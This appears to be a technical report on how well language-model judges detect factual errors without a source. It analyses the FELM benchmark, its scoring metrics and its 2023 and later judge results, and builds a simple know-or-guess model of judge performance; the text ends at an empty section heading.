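# Detecting factual errors without a source: how far an AI judge is limited by what it knows

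## What it means to detect a factual error without a source

Large language models write fluent text, and some of it is false. Checking it by hand is slow, so developers often use a second language model to do it. That model sometimes gets a document to check the text against, but often it gets only the text and has to rely on what it learned in training. *FELM* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of ChatGPT responses that human experts checked piece by piece, gives an example of a false claim. When asked for the name of the first woman to receive a Ph.D. in computer science, ChatGPT named Barbara Liskov and said she earned her degree from Stanford University in 1968. The annotators marked the sentence false because Mary Kenneth Keller had earned hers at the University of Wisconsin in 1965.

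Nothing in the sentence shows that it is wrong. Liskov is a real computer scientist, she did take a doctorate at Stanford in 1968, and the date is plausible for so young a field. To reject the sentence, a reader has to know about Keller already or look her up. The mistake was also common. Roughly a decade before ChatGPT existed, London reported in *Who Earned First Computer Science Ph.D.?* that a web search for the first woman with the degree turned up numerous sources naming Liskov. Training text drawn from the web may well have contained the wrong answer many times.

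A **judge** is a language model asked to decide whether another model's text is correct. In **closed-book detection**, the judge looks for false claims without a document, a search tool or a reference answer (a known correct answer for comparison). In **source-based checking**, the judge gets a document and decides whether the text agrees with it. Closed-book detection relies entirely on **parametric knowledge**, the facts a model can recall from its trained weights alone. The term "closed-book" goes back to *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?* (2020), an experiment in which a model had to answer questions using only what its parameters stored. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a set of factuality tests for language models, scores parametric knowledge separately from a model's use of a supplied document or a search tool.

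The simplest closed-book judge is a prompt. Chen and colleagues gave theirs the question and a numbered list of segments, a segment being a stretch of a response, usually a sentence, that carries its own correct-or-wrong label. The prompt asked for the numbers of the segments that contained errors, or the words "ALL_CORRECT". Other researchers skip the written verdict and read signals inside the model. Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval*, define the task as computing a score *s* between 0 and 1, with

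*s* ≈ P(Verified | *y*),

where *y* is the wording of the claim and the model has nothing else to go on, not even the conversation that the claim came from. For "The Eiffel Tower is located in Paris" a verifier might return 0.98, working from the activations and output probabilities that the sentence produces inside the model.

Their unit is the atomic claim, a short statement of a single fact extracted from a longer text, and a segment is wrong if any of its claims is false. The Liskov sentence contains a true claim, that she earned a doctorate at Stanford in 1968, and a false one, that no woman before her had earned a doctorate in computer science.

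A judge may give no sign that it lacks a fact. In an example from *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), a model answered that Steve Carell voices Jack Kahuna Laguna in *SpongeBob SquarePants*. The judge, Qwen3-14B working without search, approved the answer and called it "a well-documented fact". After a web search, the same judge named Johnny Depp and reversed its verdict. It had also approved Chad as the North African country with a plain green flag, where the expected answer was Libya. These cases were hand-picked, so they show that confident wrong approvals happen, but not how often.

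### Truth and agreement with a document

Source-based checking tests whether a claim agrees with a given source, while closed-book detection tests whether it is true, so the two can give different results. ChatGPT's sentence about Liskov, for example, is false, but it would agree with its source if a judge were given one of the web pages that London found. Sources can also conflict, as two University of Wisconsin publications do on a related claim. Ryan (2019), in *Sister Mary Kenneth Keller (PhD, 1965)*, calls Keller the first person in the US to earn a PhD in computer science, with a footnote that Washington University in St. Louis awarded another on the same day. On Wisconsin's *On, Alumnae* (2019) reports that the man at Washington University accepted his diploma earlier that day. A judge checking whether Keller was the first person would accept the claim if given Ryan's page and reject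 it if given *On, Alumnae*.

So a label such as "false" in a benchmark also rests on documents that somebody chose to trust. The annotators' note on the Liskov item repeats On Wisconsin's wording. The label is still a good one, because London went through the twelve American schools he found that had a computer science department or programme by the end of 1965, wrote to early graduates, and identified Keller and a man, Irving Tang, as the first. But his finding covers only the United States, and it counts only degrees with "computer science" officially in the name of the field or the awarding department. The question put to ChatGPT included neither limit.

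Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, put the difference between the two standards in symbols. Let *R* be the reference and *c* a claim in the answer. Write *R* ⊨ *c* when the reference supports the claim, and *R* ⊨ ¬*c* when it contradicts the claim. Then:

- an answer is unfaithful to the reference if, for some claim *c*, *R* ⊭ *c*;
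- an answer is factually wrong if, for some claim *c*, either *R* ⊨ ¬*c*, or *c* is a specific factual claim and untrue.

An answer can be factually correct but unfaithful to a reference if it adds a true detail that the reference lacks. Suppose the reference reads "Mary Kenneth Keller" and the answer reads "Mary Kenneth Keller, at the University of Wisconsin". The answer is correct, but it is unfaithful because the reference does not mention Wisconsin. Valjakka and colleagues tested automatic graders on 900 question-and-answer pairs that people had labelled for factual correctness. Graders that applied the faithfulness standard mostly erred by rejecting correct answers. Prompting them to judge factual correctness instead brought their verdicts closer to the human labels for most pairings of judge and answering model.

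Some errors can be detected only by checking a document, so they lie outside closed-book detection. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a user who asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The system retrieved three passages and answered that the cost could not be determined from them, although one gave a range of 100 to 300 dollars per square foot. A judge given only the answer reported no error in any of three runs, but flagged the answer once it also had the passages. Knowing more about building costs would not have helped the judge, because the false claim was about what the passages contained.

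Much of the literature uses "hallucination" for both cases. *HalluLens* (2025) reserves the word for text that is inconsistent with the user's input or the model's training data, and uses "factuality" for whether text agrees with established knowledge of the world. ChatGPT's answer about Liskov is a factual error, but under the *HalluLens* definition it might not be a hallucination if the model's training text named her as often as London's search results did.

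### Errors of knowledge and errors of reasoning

Chen and colleagues class the Liskov answer as a knowledge error. In another of their items, ChatGPT had to say which word does not belong among inch, kilogram, centimetre and yard. It picked yard, reasoning that a yard measures distance and distance differs from length. A judge needs no rare fact to catch this, because inches, centimetres and yards all measure length and a kilogram measures mass. This is a reasoning error, meaning a faulty inference or a miscalculation, and a judge can find it by working through the text again. In a third item, a user asked whether to worry that New Year's Day 2023 fell on a Friday the 13th, and ChatGPT told the user not to worry about "the fact" that it did. A judge can catch this in much the same way, because New Year's Day is always the 1st. The annotators classed the reply as a "fooled" error, their term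 for a response that is taken in by a false premise or a joke in the question.

The border is not sharp. Even the puzzle requires knowing that a kilogram is a unit of mass, but practically any judge knows that, which is not true of the fact needed for the Liskov item. Some items in other categories also depend on a fact. Asked for online courses in Python, ChatGPT listed *Python Crash Course* by Eric Matthes, which the annotators called irrelevant because it is a book. A judge that didn't know the book would probably take it for a course.

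Longer reasoning may help a judge find a bad inference, but it cannot supply facts about Keller to a model that has learned nothing about her. Benchmark totals tend to hide this difference. In FELM, 270 of the 785 false segments come from the mathematics and reasoning questions, where every error counts as a reasoning error, so an overall score mixes the ability to find bad reasoning with the ability to recognize false facts.

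### Where such judges work

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) reports that developers use judges to measure how well a model performs, to improve a model through rewards or feedback, and to build datasets. When measuring performance, the judge often has a known correct answer to compare against. *CompassVerifier* (2025) calls this kind of grading "objective judgment", as opposed to rating a response's usefulness or creativity. With an answer key, the judge mostly has to recognise a match. But long responses make many claims that a short key does not cover, and for those the judge must rely on its own knowledge. Kumar and colleagues observe that general-purpose judges see the user's prompt and the answer, but only sometimes a rubric or a reference answer. Judges therefore commonly have to check factual claims closed-book.

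Chen and colleagues had a different use in mind, a system that highlights the false passages in a chatbot's reply, explains each error and links to evidence. If such a system misses an error, the user may go on believing something false, and if it raises too many false alarms, the user learns to ignore the highlighting.

Judges also score outputs during training. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) covers post-training, the stage at which developers shape the behaviour of a model that has already learned from a large body of text, in tasks where no program can check the answer. The judge's score serves as the reward, so the model receives no penalty for a false claim the judge accepts. Vazhentsev and colleagues hope that closed-book verifiers can supply such rewards, since searching for evidence on every claim takes extra time and introduces errors.

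### Scoring a judge

Researchers measure a judge by running it on text that people have already labelled and counting its correct and incorrect verdicts. Flagging a segment means calling it wrong. In FELM, roughly 18 of every 100 segments are false.

- The **detection rate**, which many papers call recall, is the share of the 18 false segments that the judge flags.
- The **false-alarm rate** is the share of the 82 correct segments that it flags.
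- **Precision** is the share of its flags that land on false segments.
- **F1** is the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, 2 × precision × detection rate ÷ (precision + detection rate). It stays low if either of them is low.
- **Balanced accuracy** is the mean of the detection rate and the share of correct segments left unflagged. Chance is 50%.

Five invented judges show how these measures behave.

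| Judge | False segments flagged (of 18) | Correct segments flagged (of 82) | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Precision | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags everything | 18 | 82 | 100% | 100% | 18% | 30.5% | 50% |
| Flags nothing | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | undefined | 0% | 50% |
| Flags half at random | 9 | 41 | 50% | 50% | 18% | 26.5% | 50% |
| Cautious | 3 | 0 | 16.7% | 0% | 100% | 28.6% | 58.3% |
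| Competent | 9 | 4 | 50% | 4.9% | 69.2% | 58.1% | 72.6% |

A judge that flags every segment doesn't show which ones contain errors, yet its F1 is about 30%. It catches every error and 18 in 100 of its flags are correct, so its F1 is 2 × 0.18 × 1 ÷ 1.18, or 0.305. That is higher than the F1 of the cautious judge, which never raises a false alarm. F1 doesn't count correct segments that a judge leaves unflagged. Balanced accuracy does, and it gives the judge that flags everything the mean of 100% and 0%, or 50%, which is chance. Plain accuracy has the opposite problem, because a judge that flags nothing is right about 82 segments in 100.

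A real judge can flag correct statements almost as often as false ones. Vicuna-33B, an open-weight model that Chen and colleagues tested in 2023, had an F1 of 28.9% and a balanced accuracy of 50.6%. Together with its detection rate, those figures imply that it flagged about 73% of the false segments and about 72% of the correct ones.

The F1 of a judge that flags everything also depends on the test set. If a share *p* of the items is false, the F1 is 2*p* ÷ (1 + *p*). That gives 50% for whole responses in FELM, a third of which contain an error, and 67% for a test set split evenly between true and false. An F1 of 50% can therefore be respectable on one benchmark and worse than flagging everything on another. Precision also depends on the share of false items. If the competent judge keeps the same detection and false-alarm rates on text in which only 2 segments in 100 are false, it raises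 about five false alarms for each error it catches, and its precision drops from 69% to about 17%. As models make fewer mistakes, users of a judge of constant quality will find that more of its flags are false alarms.

All of these measures require a yes-or-no verdict. A judge that returns a score, such as the *s* of Vazhentsev and colleagues, needs a cut-off below which a claim counts as false, and each cut-off has its own detection rate and false-alarm rate. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots these two rates against each other for all cut-offs. The area under it, **ROC-AUC**, is the probability that a randomly chosen false segment gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting half. The 100 segments contain 18 × 82 = 1,476 such pairs, so a judge that orders 1,107 of them correctly has a ROC-AUC of 75%. Random scoring again gives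 50% on average. For a judge that gives only yes-or-no verdicts, the curve has a single point between its two ends, and the area under it equals the balanced accuracy.

ROC-AUC does not measure whether the cut-off is sensible. A judge that gives every false segment a lower *s* than every correct one has an ROC-AUC of 100%, even if its detection rate is zero because it never scores below 0.2 and flags only segments that score below 0.1.

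## FELM: how the benchmark was built and what its judges scored

Chen and colleagues wanted to test judges on mistakes that a chatbot makes in ordinary use. Earlier benchmarks mostly covered short claims or summaries, and HaluEval, which also appeared in 2023, contains errors that its makers deliberately induced in ChatGPT. Responses in FELM average 89 tokens (words or pieces of words), while the average for the five benchmarks that Chen and colleagues list for comparison ranges from 7 to 37.

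### From prompts to labelled segments

FELM's prompts cover five domains: world knowledge, science and technology, writing and recommendation, mathematics, and reasoning. Many of the world-knowledge questions come from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that lead models to repeat common falsehoods. Others come from the question site Quora and public lists of ChatGPT's errors. The science questions come mainly from Quora, exam-style tests and the same lists. For writing and recommendation, Chen and colleagues drafted a few requests and had ChatGPT generate similar ones. Most reasoning prompts are school-level word problems from the GSM8K dataset, and many mathematics prompts come from the MATH dataset. Chen and colleagues picked problems from both datasets that text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, had answered wrongly.

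This selection favours questions that models tend to get wrong, so the share of wrong answers in FELM probably overstates how often ChatGPT erred in 2023. A judge with the same detection and false-alarm rates would have lower precision on everyday text.

ChatGPT answered each prompt without being given examples or sources. A standard sentence splitter then divided the ordinary prose into segments. Such tools handle lists and formulas poorly, so ChatGPT divided the recommendation and mathematics responses, under instructions to keep each segment self-contained.

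Chen and colleagues first tried crowd workers as annotators but could not get good enough labels, so six experts, including some of the paper's authors, did the work instead. Two experts labelled each response, using web search to find evidence. For each false segment, they chose an error type (knowledge, reasoning, irrelevant or fooled) and wrote down what was wrong. In the domains that depend on outside facts, they also saved links to the pages they relied on. If the two disagreed, they settled the label in a discussion with one of the authors. Another person then reviewed the whole dataset. The authors later checked the references of 100 random items and found no unreliable pages.

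| Domain | Responses | Responses with an error | Segments | False segments | Annotators' agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World knowledge | 184 | 46.2% | 532 | 147 | 81.5% |
| Science and technology | 125 | 31.2% | 683 | 101 | 87.7% |
| Writing and recommendation | 136 | 34.6% | 1,586 | 267 | 96.6% |
| Mathematics | 194 | 33.0% | 599 | 122 | 94.2% |
| Reasoning | 208 | 22.6% | 1,025 | 148 | 94.5% |
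| All | 847 | 33.3% | 4,425 | 785 | 91.3% |

These figures come from the paper's table of statistics. The running text gives 817 responses and 3,948 segments, presumably from an earlier version of the data. Public copies contain one or two more segments than the table. The project page, *Benchmarking Factuality Evaluation of Large Language Models* by Chen, Zhao and colleagues, lists 4,427, and AIMS's *FELM (released ChatGPT segment annotations)*, an entry in a Stanford database, lists 4,426.

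A third of FELM's false segments are in the writing and recommendation domain, and they come from only 47 responses, so a few long answers weigh heavily in any segment-level score.

The agreement figures are high partly because most segments are correct, so two annotators who rarely flag errors will mostly agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring how much of the possible agreement above chance the annotators reached. If each annotator flagged about as many segments as are marked wrong in the final labels, kappa is roughly 0.51 for science and 0.54 for world knowledge, against 0.78 to 0.88 in the other three domains. By this estimate, experts with a search engine disagreed most in the two domains that test factual knowledge most directly. Their discussions may have resolved most of these disagreements, but some of the "errors" that judges miss in these domains are probably debatable.

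### Four set-ups and two units

Chen and colleagues tested three judges: Vicuna-33B and the March 2023 versions of ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and GPT-4. They ran each judge in four set-ups. The prompts printed in the paper for the factual domains all include one worked example, an answer about the number of nuclear power plants in the world.

- **Plain prompt.** The judge lists the false segments, as in the prompt described earlier. Only this set-up and the next are closed-book.
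- **Chain of thought.** The judge writes out its reasoning before the list.
- **Reference link.** The judge also gets the web addresses that the annotators saved. It cannot open them, but an address often contains the title of the page. The one for the Liskov item includes the name Mary Kenneth Keller.
- **Reference document.** Chen and colleagues fetched the linked pages, cut them into chunks of 512 tokens and gave the judge the most relevant chunk of each. They chose the chunk with BM25, a standard formula that ranks passages by the words they share with a query.

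The chain-of-thought prompt was a weak test of reasoning. The judge was told to explain only the segments that contained errors and to write nothing if all were correct, so it had to identify a segment as possibly wrong before reasoning about it. Chen and colleagues also capped the judge's output for detection at 100 tokens, enough for two or three sentences, and mention no exception for chain of thought.

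Each set-up also had a claim-based variant, in which the model first broke every segment into atomic claims. From a sentence about the World Happiness Report, for example, it would extract the claims that the report is annual, that a United Nations network publishes it, and that it ranks countries by happiness. The judge then checked the claims, and a segment counted as false if the judge found any of its claims false.

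This rule can multiply false alarms. A judge that wrongly flags 5% of correct claims, independently of one another, will wrongly flag about 14% (1 − 0.95³) of correct segments with three claims. GPT-4's results fit that pattern. With the plain prompt, judging claim by claim raised its detection rate only from 24.4% to 25.9%, while its false-alarm rate rose from about 3% to about 7%. With chain of thought, the false-alarm rate rose from about 3% to about 17%. The weaker judges did better when judging claim by claim. With the plain prompt, Vicuna-33B's balanced accuracy rose from 50.6% to 56.5%.

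FELM has no reference links for its mathematics and reasoning domains, and the steps of a solution depend on one another too closely to separate into claims. The overall scores for the link, document and claim variants therefore use the segment-based scores for these two domains.

### What the judges scored in 2023

The table gives segment-level results across all five domains, with the judge assessing whole segments. The false-alarm rates are calculated from the precision and detection rates that Chen and colleagues report.

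| Judge and set-up | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-33B, plain | 73.3% | 72.0% | 28.9% | 50.6% |
| ChatGPT, plain | 2.9% | 3.4% | 4.9% | 49.7% |
| ChatGPT, document | 10.1% | 3.9% | 15.7% | 53.1% |
| GPT-4, plain | 24.4% | 3.0% | 35.4% | 60.7% |
| GPT-4, chain of thought | 30.4% | 3.1% | 42.0% | 63.7% |
| GPT-4, link | 33.2% | 3.1% | 45.0% | 65.1% |
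| GPT-4, document | 39.2% | 5.0% | 48.3% | 67.1% |
| Flagging every segment | 100% | 100% | 30.1% | 50.0% |

With the plain prompt, only GPT-4 did better than chance at telling false segments from correct ones. Vicuna-33B and ChatGPT differed in their **default verdict**, the answer a judge gives when it cannot tell. Vicuna-33B mostly answered "wrong", while ChatGPT nearly always answered "correct" and found about 23 of the 785 false segments.

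Chen and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT failed because it had written the errors itself, and a model may find its own mistakes harder to spot. They cannot confirm or rule this out from their data, because ChatGPT wrote every response in FELM. Vicuna-33B also scored at chance, though it had not written the errors, so ChatGPT's result may need no special explanation.

With the reference document, GPT-4's F1 rose by 12.9 points and ChatGPT's by 10.8. The figures in the paper's text are 5.5 and 6.4, which do not match its table. GPT-4's balanced accuracy rose by 6.4 points, but even with the document, GPT-4 missed about three in five false segments.

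F1 is a poor measure of these judges, especially on whole responses, where flagging every response scores 50%. With the plain prompt, Vicuna-33B scored 49.4% when it worked by claims, and GPT-4 scored 48.3%. Balanced accuracy reverses this order, with 50.0% for flagging every response, 52.9% for Vicuna-33B and 63.8% for GPT-4.

An experiment with ChatGPT had the same problem. Chen and colleagues sampled nine chain-of-thought verdicts for each response and took a majority vote, a technique called self-consistency. The response-level F1 rose from 11.0% to 23.1%, and they concluded that the technique greatly improved the judge. But the precision of its flags fell from 39.1% to 29.4%, below the 33.3% that random flagging would achieve, and its balanced accuracy fell from 50.7% to about 48%. The vote made ChatGPT flag more responses without making it better at picking out the false ones.

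### Reasoning compared with science

GPT-4's overall scores hide large differences between the domains.

| Domain | Detection rate, plain | False-alarm rate, plain | Detection rate, chain of thought | Detection rate, document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 46.6% | 5.6% | 60.1% | no references |
| Mathematics | 30.3% | 7.3% | 32.0% | no references |
| World knowledge | 27.2% | 3.1% | 36.7% | 40.1% |
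| Writing and recommendation | 12.7% | 0.3% | 15.4% | 44.2% |
| Science and technology | 11.8% | 1.4% | 15.7% | 24.5% |

On the reasoning questions, GPT-4 caught almost half of the false segments with the plain prompt and 60% with chain of thought. On science and technology, it caught about 12 of 101 with the plain prompt, and chain of thought added only about four more. The gap fits the earlier distinction between reasoning errors and knowledge errors, since many of the science errors involve research findings or citations that ChatGPT made up.

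In the three domains that have references, GPT-4 found about 86 of 515 false segments (17%) with the plain prompt and about 202 (39%) with the reference document. In mathematics and reasoning together, it found 39% without any document.

Chen and colleagues attribute the poor results on writing and recommendation to the length of the responses, which makes sparse errors hard to find. Length cannot be the whole reason, because GPT-4 caught more than three times as many errors in equally long responses when it had the documents.

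The document was less useful for science. At the response level, GPT-4 caught 13 of the 39 wrong responses with the document and 10 without it, but it also wrongly flagged 16 of the 86 correct responses, up from 6. Its balanced accuracy therefore fell slightly. The single chunk taken from each page may often have lacked the relevant passage, and the judge may have treated missing support as a sign of error.

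We would expect these patterns if missing knowledge limits the judge, but FELM does not prove that it does. Chen and colleagues did not test whether GPT-4 knew the fact behind each false segment. The domains also differ in response length and in how reliable the labels are, and the annotators agreed much more on reasoning than on science.

### What limits the results

All of FELM's errors come from one chatbot, ChatGPT, in early 2023. Newer models probably make fewer errors that any well-read judge would notice, so those that remain may be harder to catch. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a judge's score on ChatGPT's errors may not carry over to other models' errors, and they suggest adding responses from a wider range of models.

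The document scores partly overstate what evidence can do, because a person had already found a page that settles the question, whereas a search pipeline has to find that page itself. They also partly understate it, because the judge received only about 400 words from each page. Chen and colleagues did not test longer extracts, so their results don't show how large this second effect is.

A label can go out of date when the facts change. The worked example in the judges' prompts marks as false the statement that the world has 440 operating reactors, based on a page that listed 410 operable ones as of May 2023. That count changes whenever a plant opens or closes. A judge with more recent knowledge could correctly disagree with such a label and still be scored as wrong.

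FELM's data have been public since 2023, and some of its questions come from older public tests. A judge trained later may have seen the questions and possibly the labels, so a high score could reflect memory of the benchmark. This is a serious problem for closed-book detection, because the test is supposed to measure which facts the judge learned from other text.

### Later results on FELM

A June 2025 copy of the project's leaderboard on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, still lists only the three judges from 2023. It reports each judge's best set-up, so GPT-4 is scored with the reference document and Vicuna-33B without it.

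Goel, Schwartz and Qi (2025), in *Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency*, used FELM to test a method called FINCH-ZK. "Zero-knowledge" here means that the method uses no database or search tool. Several models answer the original question, each from a reworded version of the prompt. A judge then compares every sentence of the response with every sampled answer and decides whether the sample supports it, contradicts it or leaves it open. The score of a sentence *b* is a weighted average over the samples,

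score(*b*) = Σ *w*ⱼ *s*ⱼ ÷ Σ *w*ⱼ,

where *s*ⱼ is 0 if sample *j* supports the sentence, 0.5 if it leaves the matter open and 1 if it contradicts the sentence, and *w*ⱼ is the weight of the sample. Suppose that ten samples have equal weight, six contradict the sentence, two support it and two leave it open. The score is then 0.7, and the method flags the sentence if that is above its cut-off.

In one of their examples, a response said that the computer scientist Leslie Lamport earned his doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley. The method flagged that sentence and corrected the university to Brandeis. This works because the comparison lets the judge draw on what all the models learned, and enough of them know the fact. It would work less well on the Liskov question if the other models had learned the same wrong answer from the web. Goel and colleagues concede that models may consistently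 repeat the same false content, and that their agreement then makes the error look reliable.

FINCH-ZK reached a sentence-level balanced accuracy of 69.8%, higher than the 67.1% GPT-4 got when given the reference documents. That comparison is hard to interpret, because Goel and colleagues copied the GPT-4 scores from the 2023 paper and ran their own method with models from 2025. SelfCheckGPT, an older method that also compares a response with sampled answers, got 68.7% in their tests, so most of the gain over GPT-4 did not depend on anything new in FINCH-ZK. FINCH-ZK also scored 69.8% when all the samples came from Claude 4 Sonnet instead of several models.

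Changing the judge mattered more. When the judge checked all the sentences in a single query, balanced accuracy was 72.9% with the standard judge and 80.1% with Claude 4 Sonnet. Claude 4 Sonnet detected 86.7% of the false sentences, against 24.4% for GPT-4 with the plain prompt in 2023. It also flagged about 26% of the correct sentences, so nearly six in ten of its flags were false alarms. For a system that highlights errors to users, GPT-4's more cautious verdicts might be preferable, although they miss three quarters of the errors. The 80.1% is the best result from several variants tried on the same data, so part of it may be luck.

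*Lowest Span Confidence* (2026) scores each finished FELM response by the probability that three small open models (Llama-2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B) assign to its words, without asking any model for a verdict. None of the three had to be the model that wrote the response. The paper also reports that all such confidence-based detectors catch few of the errors that the model generates with high confidence on RAGTruth, a separate dataset of answers written from supplied documents. A plausible but false sentence like the one about Liskov is probably one of these errors.

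*AutoSchemaKG* (2025) used FELM to compare knowledge bases for retrieval and kept the plain prompt for mathematics and reasoning. Its printed formula for balanced accuracy adds the two rates without halving the sum, so its calculation needs checking before its figures are compared with those of Chen and colleagues.

### Other tests of judges on factual errors

*FindTheFlaws* (2025) describes FELM as perhaps the closest dataset to its own, because both use expert annotators, cover several domains, and locate and explain each error. *FindTheFlaws* concentrates on errors that only a specialist can find in answers to difficult questions, whereas a patient layperson could check the answers to most of FELM's questions with a search engine.

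*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent scores for closed-book judging. It compares GPT-6 Sol, a general-purpose model, with five "decision models", which choose between fixed labels and give a probability for each label instead of writing text. For factual errors, the judges saw the response and any instruction behind it, but no source. The responses came from two datasets. FavaBench contains answers by ChatGPT and Llama models in which people marked the errors. HADTest contains responses into which GPT-4o inserted one error each, and two annotators checked the result.

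Liu and colleagues separate contradictions, which conflict with known facts, from fabrications, which nobody can verify or support. GPT-6 Sol had a balanced accuracy of 81.6% on contradictions and 82.0% on fabrications. These and its other reported scores imply that it caught about 79% of the contradictions and 73% of the fabrications, and had false-alarm rates of about 16% and 9%. The best decision models had a balanced accuracy of 78.9% on contradictions and 82.7% on fabrications. They were also far cheaper. Judging 1,621 responses for contradictions cost about $3.33 with GPT-6 Sol and less than two cents with the best decision model.

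The FELM figure most comparable to the pooled 82.0% is GPT-4's 63.8% on whole responses in 2023. Some of the 18-point difference must come from better judges, but the test is also different. FavaBench has fewer than 400 items per error type, so more than three quarters of the pooled items come from HADTest, where the errors are artificial. On HADTest, all six judges scored 12 to 18 points higher on fabrications than on contradictions, while there was no consistent gap on FavaBench. Inserted fabrications may be easier to notice than those a model produces unprompted, in which case the pooled figure is too high. A problem with the labels lowers it, because a response that counts as free of contradictions may still contain a fabrication, and a judge that objects to it is marked as raising a false alarm.

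GPT-6 Sol was also often confident when it was wrong. Averaged over the five kinds of error in the study, which include conflicts with a source and breaches of instructions, it gave 88% of its decisions a confidence of at least 0.9. It was that confident in 69% of its mistakes.

Judges can still approve nearly everything, as ChatGPT once did. *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026) tested judges on the replies of mental-health chatbots, and the GPT models caught 9.3% of the hallucinations in a custom dataset and 1.6% in a public one. These low rates may be due more to unclear standards than to gaps in the judges' knowledge, since therapeutic advice is often subjective and the study attributes them to a lack of field-specific guidance.

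*Delulu* (2026) covers code generation, which Chen and colleagues left out. Its 1,951 samples include code completions with invented elements, such as imports of packages that do not exist. Its labels are more reliable than FELM's because the benchmark's makers ran the code as well as having people review it. Claude Opus 4.5 missed about 6% of the invented completions. *Delulu* attributes this to incomplete knowledge of which packages exist and treats it as the main bottleneck. The stronger judges accepted at least 89% of the correct completions, so they may have wrongly rejected as many as 11%, and these false alarms may be just as large a problem.

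Errors in text written by people appear to be harder to detect. In *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026), GPT-5.4 was the best of the models given a few worked examples, with an F1 of 43.8% for sentences and 52.0% for words.

| Benchmark | Text | Origin of the errors | Result for a recent judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| FELM | ChatGPT responses from 2023 | Unprompted | Claude 4 Sonnet with sampled answers: 80.1% balanced accuracy on sentences |
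| FavaBench and HADTest, pooled by Liu and colleagues | Responses of language models | Unprompted in FavaBench, inserted by GPT-4o in HADTest | GPT-6 Sol: about 82% balanced accuracy |
| *Delulu* | Code completions | Invented elements such as packages | Claude Opus 4.5: misses about 6% of the inventions |
| *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* | Text by people | Mistakes of several categories, such as antonyms | GPT-5.4: 43.8% F1 on sentences |

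The scores in the last column cannot be used to rank difficulty, because they use different measures and F1 depends on the share of false items. Unlike FELM, the study of human-written text labels how hard each error is to detect. Most of the study's items require outside knowledge. The main exception is wrong antonyms, which a reader can usually notice from the surrounding sentences.

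## Why knowledge limits detection: a simple model and the formal results

Chen and colleagues did not test what their judges knew, so this report uses its own two-number model, given below, to work out what scores a judge would get if missing knowledge were its only weakness. Psychologists use models of the same form to separate memory from guessing in recognition tests.

### A judge that either knows or guesses

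For each segment, the judge knows the relevant fact with probability *k*, and its verdict is then right. Otherwise it has nothing to go on, and it flags the segment with probability *g* whether the segment is false or correct. This gives

detection rate = *k* + (1 − *k*)*g*

false-alarm rate = (1 − *k*)*g*

Guessing adds the same amount to both rates, so it disappears from the difference between them:

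detection rate − false-alarm rate = *k*

balanced accuracy = (1 + *k*) ÷ 2

Suppose a judge with *k* = 0.5 and *g* = 0.1 checks 100 segments, 18 of them false. It flags the 9 false segments whose facts it knows and about 1 of the other 9, so it detects 55% of the errors. It knows the facts behind 41 of the correct segments and flags about 4 of the other 41, a false-alarm rate of 5%. The difference between the two rates is 50 points, and the balanced accuracy is 75%. To reach a balanced accuracy of 90%, the judge would have to know the facts behind 80% of the segments.

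The number *g* expresses the default verdict, which is "correct" when *g* is near 0 and "wrong" when it is near 1. Since *g* equals the false-alarm rate divided by 1 − *k*, the two published rates are enough to calculate both numbers. For FELM's segments they come to:

| Judge and set-up | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | *k* | *g* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-33B, plain | 73.3% | 72.0% | 0.01 | 0.73 |
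| ChatGPT, plain | 2.9% | 3.4% | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| GPT-4, plain | 24.4% | 3.0% | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| GPT-4, chain of thought | 30.4% | 3.1% | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| GPT-4, link | 33.2% | 3.1% | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| GPT-4, document | 39.2% | 5.0% | 0.34 | 0.08 |

In the last two rows, *k* also covers facts that the judge took from the link or the document. In the three domains with references, the document raised *k* from about 0.16 to 0.35.

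For both Vicuna-33B and ChatGPT, *k* is within one standard error of zero. If *k* is exactly zero, a judge with *g* = 0.73 has an F1 of about 28.5% on FELM, and a judge with *g* = 0.03 has an F1 of about 5%. The reported scores were 28.9% and 4.9%, so the default verdict explains almost all of the gap between the two judges. Taking the majority vote of nine ChatGPT verdicts also seems to raise *g* without raising *k*.

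If a share *p* of the segments is false, a judge that flags more of what it does not know (a higher *g*) raises its F1 when *k* is below *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) and lowers it when *k* is above. In FELM that threshold is 0.22, and GPT-4's *k* with the plain prompt was almost exactly that. If GPT-4 had kept its *k* but flagged segments it did not know about as often as Vicuna did, it would have flagged 79% of the false segments and 57% of the correct ones. Its F1 would still have been about 35%, although users would find the two versions very different.

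In this model, a judge that knows nothing about a segment should flag it only if a missed error is more than (1 − *p*) ÷ *p* times as bad as a false alarm, where *p* is the share of segments that are false. That threshold is about 4.6 for FELM, and 49 for text in which 2% of the segments are false.

Recent judges have a much higher *k*. Liu and colleagues' figures for GPT-6 Sol imply a *k* of about 0.63 on contradictions and 0.64 on fabrications, though many of those errors were artificial. When Claude 4 Sonnet judged FELM's sentences with sampled answers for comparison, *k* was about 0.60 and *g* about 0.67, so its default verdict was closer to Vicuna's than to GPT-4's.

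### What the model leaves out

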